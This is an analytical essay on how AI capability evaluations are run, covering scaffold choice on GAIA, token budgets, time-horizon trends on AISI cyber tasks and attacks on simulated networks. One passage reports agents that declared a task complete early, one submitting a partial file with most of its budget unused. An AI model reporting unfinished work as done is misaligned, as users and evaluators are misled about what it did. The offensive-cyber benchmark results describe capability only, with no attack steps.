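The main result is that Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, with an interval of 21 to 36 points. This figure, like the table, excludes attempts that ended because of a defect in Anthropic's API. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points, with an interval of 7 to 22.

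The true gap probably lies between the two. Counting the affected attempts as failures is too harsh, because the defect did not reflect the model's ability. But Starace traced the defect to attempts in which the software had removed earlier web addresses from the conversation to save space. These attempts are long, so they probably involve harder questions. Leaving them out may therefore inflate the scores of the two planning scaffolds, the only ones the defect affected.

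A larger problem is that the scaffolds did not all have the same tools. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges. Only the two planning scaffolds can be compared without this problem, and their scores for Opus 4.7 differ by about one point. Much of the 28-point gap may come from the tools.

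Measuring the gap as the best score minus the worst also exaggerates small effects. This difference can never be negative, so its interval will almost always exclude zero, even if the scaffolds are equally good. For GPT-5.5 the gap is 6 points, with an interval of 2 to 13. Comparing the same two scaffolds directly gives an interval of −2 to 13, which is consistent with no difference.

The choice of scaffold still had a substantial effect on two models in the clean comparison. Haiku 4.5 did far better with the rater, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a single plan. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing only one of these models would have used the worse scaffold for the other.

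### From a higher score to a hidden ability

When a new scaffold raises a score, the model may have had the ability all along. This explanation is most convincing when the change removes an obstacle. For example, Singapore's first GSM8K score was too low because of problems with answer extraction and token limits, and fixing them did not change the model's math ability.

A higher score is less convincing evidence of a model's own ability when the scaffold contributes knowledge or judgment. AISI's improved cyber prompt included material on attack patterns from CAPEC, a public catalogue of ways to attack software. That material may have given the model new information or only cued what it had learned in training. Tools create the same uncertainty. When an agent runs a ready-made program to break weak encryption, it shows that it can find and use the program, but not that it could do the mathematics.

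Two experiments would help separate these cases. Evaluators could remove the specialist content, keep the rest of the scaffold, and measure how much of the gain remains. They could also give the full scaffold to a much weaker model. If its score rose nearly as high as the stronger model's, most of the performance would be due to the scaffold. On GAIA's harder questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 51 percent with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and Opus 4.7 scored 84 percent, so much of the performance there still depended on the model.

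Whether a skill comes from the model or the scaffold may matter less when estimating risk, since an attacker can use a public scaffold as easily as an evaluator can. But the result then describes the model and its software together, so it may change when either does. Members of the Network agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but AISI reports that they have not settled how to do it.

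Gains on one model do not reliably predict gains on another. Chain-of-thought prompts greatly improved some older models' scores on math tests, but similar prompts did not improve Models E and F's scores on cyber tasks. The tasks also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. The GAIA results are stronger evidence because the same scaffold change raised one model's score and lowered another's on the same questions.

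Starace concludes that the gains will not necessarily shrink as models improve. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but on the harder ones it was 26, 22 and 28. The large gaps for Sonnet and Opus on the harder questions appear only when the comparison includes the ReAct scaffold, which has different tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, the difference shrinks from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. Within this family, stronger models seem to depend less on how the scaffold divides up the work, though perhaps not less on having good tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point difference shows that a flagship model can still be sensitive to the division of work.

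### A simple scaffold or the strongest one

A simple, fixed scaffold makes it easier to follow progress over time, because evaluators who change the model and the scaffold together can't tell which one caused an improvement. A simple scaffold is also cheap to run, easy for another team to reproduce, and harder to tune to the test. Rankings may stay the same even when the scores are too low. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which the agents' rankings stayed stable although their absolute scores became harder to predict.

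But a fixed scaffold can still favor one model over another. On GAIA's harder questions, the highest-scoring model was GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus 4.7 with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the planner-executor. Some of these leads are within the margin of error, but results from any one scaffold would not be enough to name a best model.

Testers have reason to use the strongest scaffold because a weaker one could miss a dangerous ability. Determined users will improve their tools, and two weeks of such work at AISI added nearly 10 points. The institute warns that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it does not always build a scaffold for the model it is testing. But when testers try several scaffolds and keep the best, its score may partly reflect luck, as it may when they choose the best of several prompts.

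The strongest scaffold is the better choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because a simple one can make a capable model look harmless. Evaluators measuring progress do better with a fixed scaffold, as long as they sometimes check it against another. AISI's SWE-bench chart serves both purposes by plotting the minimal agent and the best agent as separate lines. Evaluators who can't run two full sets of tests could follow the Network's advice to try different settings on a few representative tasks first. This would catch a broken tool or a very bad temperature setting, but a few tasks are not enough to detect a 10-point difference between two working scaffolds.

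## The UK experiments on token budgets

In the international exercise on agents, doubling Model E's token limit barely improved its score. According to AISI, this was normal until recently because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so larger budgets mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, presents evidence that this changed with models released in November 2025.

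### Fifty million tokens per attempt

AISI ran the study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Each used some of its own private cyber tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes tasks of this kind as self-contained problems in areas such as cryptographic analysis. The company avoids overlap with public challenges so models can't rely on remembered solutions.

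AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both organisations tested some models released before November 2025 and some released that month.

An agent can use 50 million tokens while writing far fewer, because the whole conversation so far is counted again at every step. With 100,000 tokens of history, an agent would reach the 50 million limit in about 500 steps.

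No model in the study could fit 50 million tokens in its context window, so AISI used compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with something shorter. In a later AISI experiment, the model summarized its earlier work whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, and the agent continued from the summary.

Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones kept improving for longer as the budget grew. Models first solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Some of these late successes may be luck, since a model that can occasionally solve a task with fewer tokens may happen to succeed only after using more.

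AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates why this matters with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and a success rate of 50 percent would take a total of about 650 million, if the trend continued that far.

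Single runs were still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard tasks cost nearly $100 per run. Testing becomes expensive when runs are repeated. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

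AISI says that it made enough attempts to show the effect of larger budgets but too few to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. It also could not determine how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the model matters, but a scaffold with compaction may work better for models that write better summaries. The study covered only cyber tasks, and AISI's next experiment included other kinds.

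### Why a capped score is a lower bound

In mid-2026 AISI published a follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, which recommends reporting a capability curve instead of a single score. The curve plots the success rate against the token budget. The paper behind much of the post, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, defines it as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

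Here N is the number of attempts, s_i is the best score that attempt i reached, and κ_i is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For pass/fail tasks, S(t) is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens.

A success at 2 million tokens still counts at 50 million, so the curve cannot fall as the budget grows. The score at a cap is therefore a lower bound on what the same model and scaffold would achieve with more tokens. If the curve is still rising at the cap, a larger budget would probably raise the score.

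The bound depends on how evaluators score the attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and gave credit if any was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer from models that got no feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. A longer attempt can therefore produce a worse final answer than a short one.

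AISI can read the score at 2 million tokens from attempts that were allowed 50 million, without running the test again, but that score may understate what an agent limited to 2 million could do. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) points out that an agent may choose a different strategy when it knows it has little time or money. An agent that expects 50 million tokens may spend the first 2 million exploring, whereas one with a limit of 2 million might go straight for a quick solution. The curve would then exaggerate what the larger budget adds. METR says the size of this effect in practice is unclear.

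### The same test in other fields

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All used the same simple ReAct scaffold with compaction. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it learned whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a separate AI model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

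The team compared each score at the full budget with the score at a typical published budget. The gains below are averages over the six models and both kinds of feedback. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
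|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

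The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only 37 percent. Relative to that increase, scores were rising nearly as fast as on FrontierMath. The typical budgets for the two software benchmarks are also uncertain, because their public rankings limit time or turns rather than tokens. The team converted those limits to a range of token counts and used the top of the range. For TerminalBench, the range began at about 930,000 tokens.

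AISI's blog post reports gains that look much larger. Scores rose by about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and by about 22 percent on mathematics and academic questions. The post doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The 22 percent must be relative, because FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam each gained fewer than 12 points. FrontierMath's average score rose from about 51 to 62.5 percent, a relative increase of 23 percent. The software figure is probably relative too, which would make it a gain of roughly 13 points, but the paper doesn't give the scores at 1 million tokens needed to confirm this.

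Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they weren't. The lower figure is a better guide for users who can't check answers themselves.

HealthBench was the clear exception. All six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, and the models had no tools on this test. McFadyen and colleagues also mention the AI grader as a possible cause of the plateau. Almost every HealthBench attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer, so hardly any came near the 10 million tokens allowed. The flat curve therefore shows that the models ran out of new answers with this scaffold, but not how they would do if they had a productive way to use the remaining tokens, such as a search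 tool.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens can use them on one long attempt or on 25 attempts of 2 million each. In AISI's hypothetical example, the long attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time and a short one 5 percent. The better option depends on how that 5 percent arises.

If the model has a 5 percent chance of solving each task in a short attempt, all 25 attempts fail with probability 0.95²⁵, or 28 percent. At least one succeeds 72 percent of the time, far more often than the long attempt. If the model instead always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, its average is still 5 percent, but repeating the attempts doesn't increase the share of tasks it solves.

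In general, if task i has success probability p_i per attempt, the expected share of M tasks solved at least once in k independent attempts is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For a given average, this share is highest when the tasks are equally hard and falls as their difficulty varies more. Repetition and the long attempt would tie at about 30 percent if, for example, the model had a one-in-six chance on 30 percent of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

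The average success rate can't distinguish these cases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the related point that curves plotting success against task length compare different tasks, so they can't separate what happens during a task from differences between tasks. Repeated attempts at the same tasks give some of the missing information. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition could therefore raise its score from about one half to about two thirds, but probably not much further. If the agent had had an even chance of success on every task, a handful of attempts would have solved nearly all of them.

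McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on their five main benchmarks, dividing each full token budget among the ten. With ten attempts, the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by less than 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to its maximum. Programming and mathematics tasks seem to need long attempts, so starting again helps less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

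This comparison favors repeated attempts on the question-and-answer tests. Both strategies had the same token allowance, but a single attempt that ended because the model repeated itself left most of its tokens unused, while ten attempts could use more. The team also counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. The team did not compare the strategies on the cyber tasks, so the best way for an attacker to divide 50 million tokens remains unclear.

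At very large token budgets, long attempts may lose their advantage over repeated independent ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with up to 100 million tokens. It used Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The best of ten independent solutions beats one new solution ten times out of eleven, so drawing ten times as many solutions and keeping the best adds 400 points. The agents kept improving throughout the range, but eventually no faster than they would have by making independent attempts and keeping the best.

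### Cost per success

Irregular proposed another way to choose a budget: divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. METR's July note gives an equivalent formula for a single task,

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average cost of one attempt}}{\text{probability of success}}$$

With a very small token budget, agents almost never succeed, so the cost per success is high. A larger budget lowers that cost at first because promising attempts get to finish. The cost eventually rises again as more of the money goes to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or face a problem they can't solve. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get the most out of a model without overspending.

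That point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be far too low for finding the limit of a model's ability. In AISI's imagined case, 100 attempts with a limit of 2 million tokens each produce five successes and use at most 200 million tokens, or 40 million per success. With a limit of 50 million tokens, 100 attempts produce 30 successes. If the 70 failures run to the limit, they use 3.5 billion tokens, so each success takes at least 117 million. The smaller budget uses fewer tokens per success but would miss five sixths of the successes.

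Cost per success is an average, so it stops falling when one more success costs as much as the average so far. Successes beyond that point cost more than the earlier ones, but they may be on exactly the hard tasks that worry a government. A well-funded attacker might be willing to pay for them.

### Human time and tokens

AISI also looked for a way to predict how many tokens a task needs. It collected 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks that at least one agent had solved. For each, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the smallest number of tokens any agent had used to succeed. The results followed a power law,

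$$\text{tokens} \approx c \times (\text{human time})^{\alpha}$$

with an exponent α of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent is 1.0, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. With 0.7 it needs about five times as many. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. AISI had measured its own cyber time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

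AISI adds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. Those examples don't fit the exponents. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so with an exponent of 1.0 it would take 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Even if the one-minute task took 10,000 tokens, the week of work would take 24 million, not billions. AISI may have fitted human time as a function of tokens, which would make the growth in tokens steeper than the formula above suggests, but it doesn't say so in the post. The work behind this result was still unpublished when AISI wrote the post.

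The choice of data could also distort the slope. The data exclude long tasks that needed more tokens than the limit allowed, which makes long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do. Short tasks have more successful runs, so the lowest token count among them is more likely to be unusually low. These errors work in opposite directions, and AISI notes that individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend.

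A score that rises logarithmically with the token budget can reflect longer tasks rather than declining efficiency. For example, an agent might need 50,000 tokens for each minute of human work on eight tasks that would take an expert 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 minutes. Each doubling of the budget then lets it finish one more task and adds 12.5 points to its score. The curve looks like diminishing returns, although the agent is as efficient on the longest task as on the shortest. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that larger tasks simply take more work, as they do for people. As long as tokens grow in proportion to human time, the agent's cost stays at the same fraction of a person's. A different problem arises when an agent needs far more tokens for slightly better results on the same task, since it may then cost more than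 a human expert.

### Cases where more tokens or newer models did not help

AISI's March post mentions METR results that cast doubt on the benefits of very large budgets for some software tasks. In February, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The success curve had not clearly leveled off at the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR reran the test with 32 million. In a preliminary measurement, the time horizon barely changed. METR had suspected that agents near their limit might rush to submit whatever they had, which would make the curve rise just before the cap. Such a rise would reflect the deadline more than a shortage of tokens.

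Some agents stop before using all their tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products. Some agents did much better when the researchers stopped enforcing the limit, but in 39 of the 60 original runs the agent had declared the task complete on its own. One agent submitted a partial file with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A larger budget would not have helped that agent, but a prompt to check its work might have helped.

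The evidence on whether performance plateaus as token budgets grow is also mixed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on simulated networks. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance leveled off at some number of tokens for models from every period it examined.

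McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on four. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. If two models each have a 50 percent chance of solving a task and each makes five attempts, the newer one will score lower 38 percent of the time. AISI doesn't say in its post how much of the 10 to 30 percent would remain after allowing for this.

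### A minimum informative budget

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which involve raising the token budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. A failure at that point reflects the model's ability more than the token limit. Readers can rarely tell from published results whether a model had reached that point. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported scores on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

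AISI has not yet published a rule for setting such a budget, but the paper has a simple test for a plateau. It measures how much the score y rises over the last doubling before the cap:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a small test, luck can easily determine whether g falls above or below this threshold. FrontierMath had 12 tasks with ten attempts at each, so one success in the second half of the budget would raise the score by 0.8 points and g to 2.8, enough to count as continued growth. On the 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, two late successes out of 355 attempts would be enough. A usable rule would need an interval around g, and more attempts at the hardest tasks to narrow it.

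Those attempts are the most expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a partial remedy, optstop, which saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned runs in AISI's tests. But those tests used public benchmarks such as the MATH problem set, not hacking tasks with 50-million-token budgets, and the savings would be smaller for a team that had planned only a few repeats.

AISI also hopes to predict scores at high token budgets from runs with smaller budgets. METR's result with Opus 4.5 shows how that could go wrong, because extending the curve from 8 million tokens to 32 million would have predicted an improvement that barely appeared.

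## The UK cyber test series and its estimates of the pace of progress

Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI bases its estimates on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of those 70, it rates 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field.

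### From pass rates to a time horizon

Pass rates are a poor measure of long-run progress because they depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks and can't go above 100 percent. AISI therefore converts them into time horizons, a method that METR uses for software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model would be expected to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the suite and the model can use 2.5 million tokens on each.

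The calculation starts with an expert time for every task. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100 percent on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. In its usual form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}$$

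The number a sets how capable the model is overall, and b sets how quickly its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon:

$$t_{80} = 2^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$$

Suppose that each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success, which corresponds to b = 0.69. A model with an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes has odds of four to one on a 16-minute task. Its odds are two to one (a 67 percent chance) on a 32-minute task and even on a 64-minute task. Its 50 percent horizon is therefore 64 minutes, four times its 80 percent horizon, so readers could misjudge a horizon by a factor of four if a report omits the success rate.

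AISI estimates the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap. In each round, it draws a new set of tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws at random from the model's attempts at each task and recalculates the horizon. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form the uncertainty band. Because each round resamples tasks as well as attempts, the band includes uncertainty from which tasks AISI happened to build, but not from errors in the expert times, which stay the same in every round.

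To estimate the pace of progress, AISI takes the models that were the most capable when they came out and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

$$h(d) = h_0 \cdot 2^{d/T}$$

Here d is the release date in months after some starting point, h₀ is the horizon at that point, and T is the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart this is a straight line with slope 1/T.

### A doubling every 4.7 months

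In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower pace and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

Two other estimates give similar doubling times. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested hacking skills with help from ten professional security experts. Lyptus used a 50 percent success rate and a limit of 2 million tokens.

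| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth in horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 | 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, calculated by AISI | 4.2 | 7.2-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3-fold |

It is reassuring that these estimates agree, but they don't independently confirm each other, because they all use the same general method and many of the same companies' models. A fault in the method, such as unreliable figures for how long experts take on long tasks, could affect them all.

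The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months from 2019 onward and 5.7 months from 2024 onward. If AISI's November figure covered a longer period, that could explain part of the change in its estimate, though new models released over the winter may also explain it.

AISI recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, to test how much the estimate depended on any single model. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model created the trend. This check can't detect a problem common to all the models, and AISI acknowledges that it fitted the trend to only a few models.

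Errors in the expert times are one such problem. If every time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. But the errors may be concentrated in the longest tasks, for which AISI has only a few human timings. Suppose the horizon seems to rise from 15 minutes to 4 hours, which is four doublings. If experts could do the 4-hour tasks in 2 hours, there were only three doublings, and an apparent doubling time of 4.7 months should have been about 6.3 months.

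### Too few hard tasks

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, did far better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results reflected a faster trend or a one-time jump, partly because its test suite had become too easy to measure their abilities.

Only six tasks were longer than eight hours, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80 percent, evaluators need some tasks that it often fails, and the suite had almost none for these models.

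Six tasks are also a small sample of all the long tasks AISI could have built. If they were a random sample and a model reliably solved all six, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of such tasks it can solve would run from 61 to 100 percent, which includes values well below the 80 percent mark. The logistic curve narrows this range by using results from shorter tasks, but only by assuming that success keeps falling with length in the same smooth way beyond the range of the data.

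For each bootstrap sample, AISI draws a new set of tasks as large as the original, and each task has about a 37 percent chance of being left out. If the one long task that GPT-5.5 sometimes failed is left out, the model appears to succeed on every long task, and its calculated horizon can become extremely long. The uncertainty bands for both models therefore extend very high. According to The Decoder, the scale on AISI's chart goes up to four days.

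### What the token cap does to the trend

The 2.5 million token limit lowers scores. AISI says it kept the limit anyway because a constant limit makes new results comparable with old ones, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit produces enough failures to rank the models, but the scores then partly measure how few tokens a model needs. AISI's simple scaffold also lowers scores.

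The token budget affects the estimated doubling time as well as the horizons themselves, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. In its mid-2026 follow-up on computing budgets, AISI found that for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a larger budget made every model's horizon five times longer, the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without getting steeper, and the doubling time would stay the same.

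Two invented models show how this happens. With the small budget, the older model has a horizon of 10 minutes and the newer one, released a year later, has a horizon of 60 minutes. That is sixfold growth, or a doubling every 4.6 months. The larger budget doubles the older model's horizon to 20 minutes but raises the newer one's sixfold, to 6 hours. Growth is then eighteenfold, or a doubling every 2.9 months. Both figures are correct, but the first measures progress with a small, fixed budget and the second applies to users with a much larger one.

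Most readers would underestimate the difference from the phrase "60 percent steeper". If the whole 4.7-month trend were 60 percent steeper, yearly growth would rise from about sixfold to about seventeenfold.

The steeper trend is also the less certain of the two. AISI estimated that a larger budget raised the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks. AISI had also written in May that horizons were impossible to calculate without the cap. For the later estimate it used a penalized logistic fit, which penalizes extreme values of the curve's parameters. This gives a finite estimate even when a model solves nearly every task, but the estimate then depends partly on the size of the penalty, which AISI's post doesn't give.

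The 2-hour figure is also puzzling. Mythos Preview solved six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so its horizon should be well above two hours unless it fails many shorter tasks. AISI may have read the figure from the fitted trend line, which can lie far below the best model's horizon, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

In July 2026 AISI measured pace without using expert times, by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with older closed ones. On the 70 narrow tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI found the same matches when it used 50 million tokens and the full suite. A lag in months may be less sensitive to the budget because a larger budget raises both models' scores. The lag shows how quickly other developers catch up, but it is little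 help in judging how fast the leaders are moving. Matching models by their average scores is also imprecise when only a few candidates exist. The true lag could be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best from the open models.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must carry out a long attack from start to finish. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, there are no defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Each model usually makes ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

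AISI reports that no model it tested could complete this range with fewer than 30 million tokens, twelve times the limit on the narrow tasks.

In results AISI published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that Mythos Preview is twice as reliable as GPT-5.5, since the 95 percent Wilson intervals are 31 to 83 percent for Mythos Preview and 11 to 60 percent for GPT-5.5.

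Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it's better to compare the models directly. Together they succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If those nine successes had been distributed at random among the twenty attempts, one model or the other would have had at least six of them 37 percent of the time. The results are therefore consistent with the two models being equally capable. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60 and 30 percent, AISI would need about 42 attempts per model. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, and at that price 42 attempts would cost about $3,600 per model.

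Further attempts on this one network would not show how the models do on others. In May, AISI left its ranges out of its time horizons because it had only two. For the same reason, it said in July that its ranges gave weaker evidence than its narrow tasks for comparing open and closed models. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, whereas on the narrow tasks it had matched a model only four months older. Either open models lag further behind closed ones on long attacks, or this network happened to suit the older models.

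Small samples also make milestones unreliable. NIST reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts and that four closed models had also completed it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10. Whether a model is recorded as completing the range depends on its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten and appearing unable to finish. The interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from 2 to 40 percent.

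Counting the steps an agent completes gives more information than counting only full successes. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, a difference that a count of full successes wouldn't show if both had failed every attempt. But the agent has to take the steps in order, and they vary in difficulty. One hard step can stop a model that could have managed most of the later ones, so an average of 17 doesn't mean a model has about half the skill needed to finish. AISI points out that the step count also can't show whether an agent stopped because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

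The shaded areas in AISI's charts of these step counts show the range from the worst run to the best. Readers could mistake them for confidence intervals. A confidence interval for the average gets narrower as evaluators add runs, but the range between worst and best can only stay the same or grow.

No model had completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", until AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. This version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new release. A report should identify the exact version tested, because results from before a release may not describe the released product.

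The results on this range alone are weak evidence of a jump. If the earlier checkpoint had failed ten attempts and the two were equally capable, the newer one would still have had all three successes about 11 percent of the time. AISI also uses its other cyber results to support its wider claim that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

### Zero Energy and the setup error

After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the hardest of them, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers had deliberately left a route for the attacker in the earlier ranges, but they left none in this one. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team describe the aim in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) as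 testing whether a model can discover and exploit a route by itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A dozen attempts are plenty to detect a difference this large. The interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is 76 to 100 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's would still be 65 to 99 percent if its interrupted attempt were counted as a failure.

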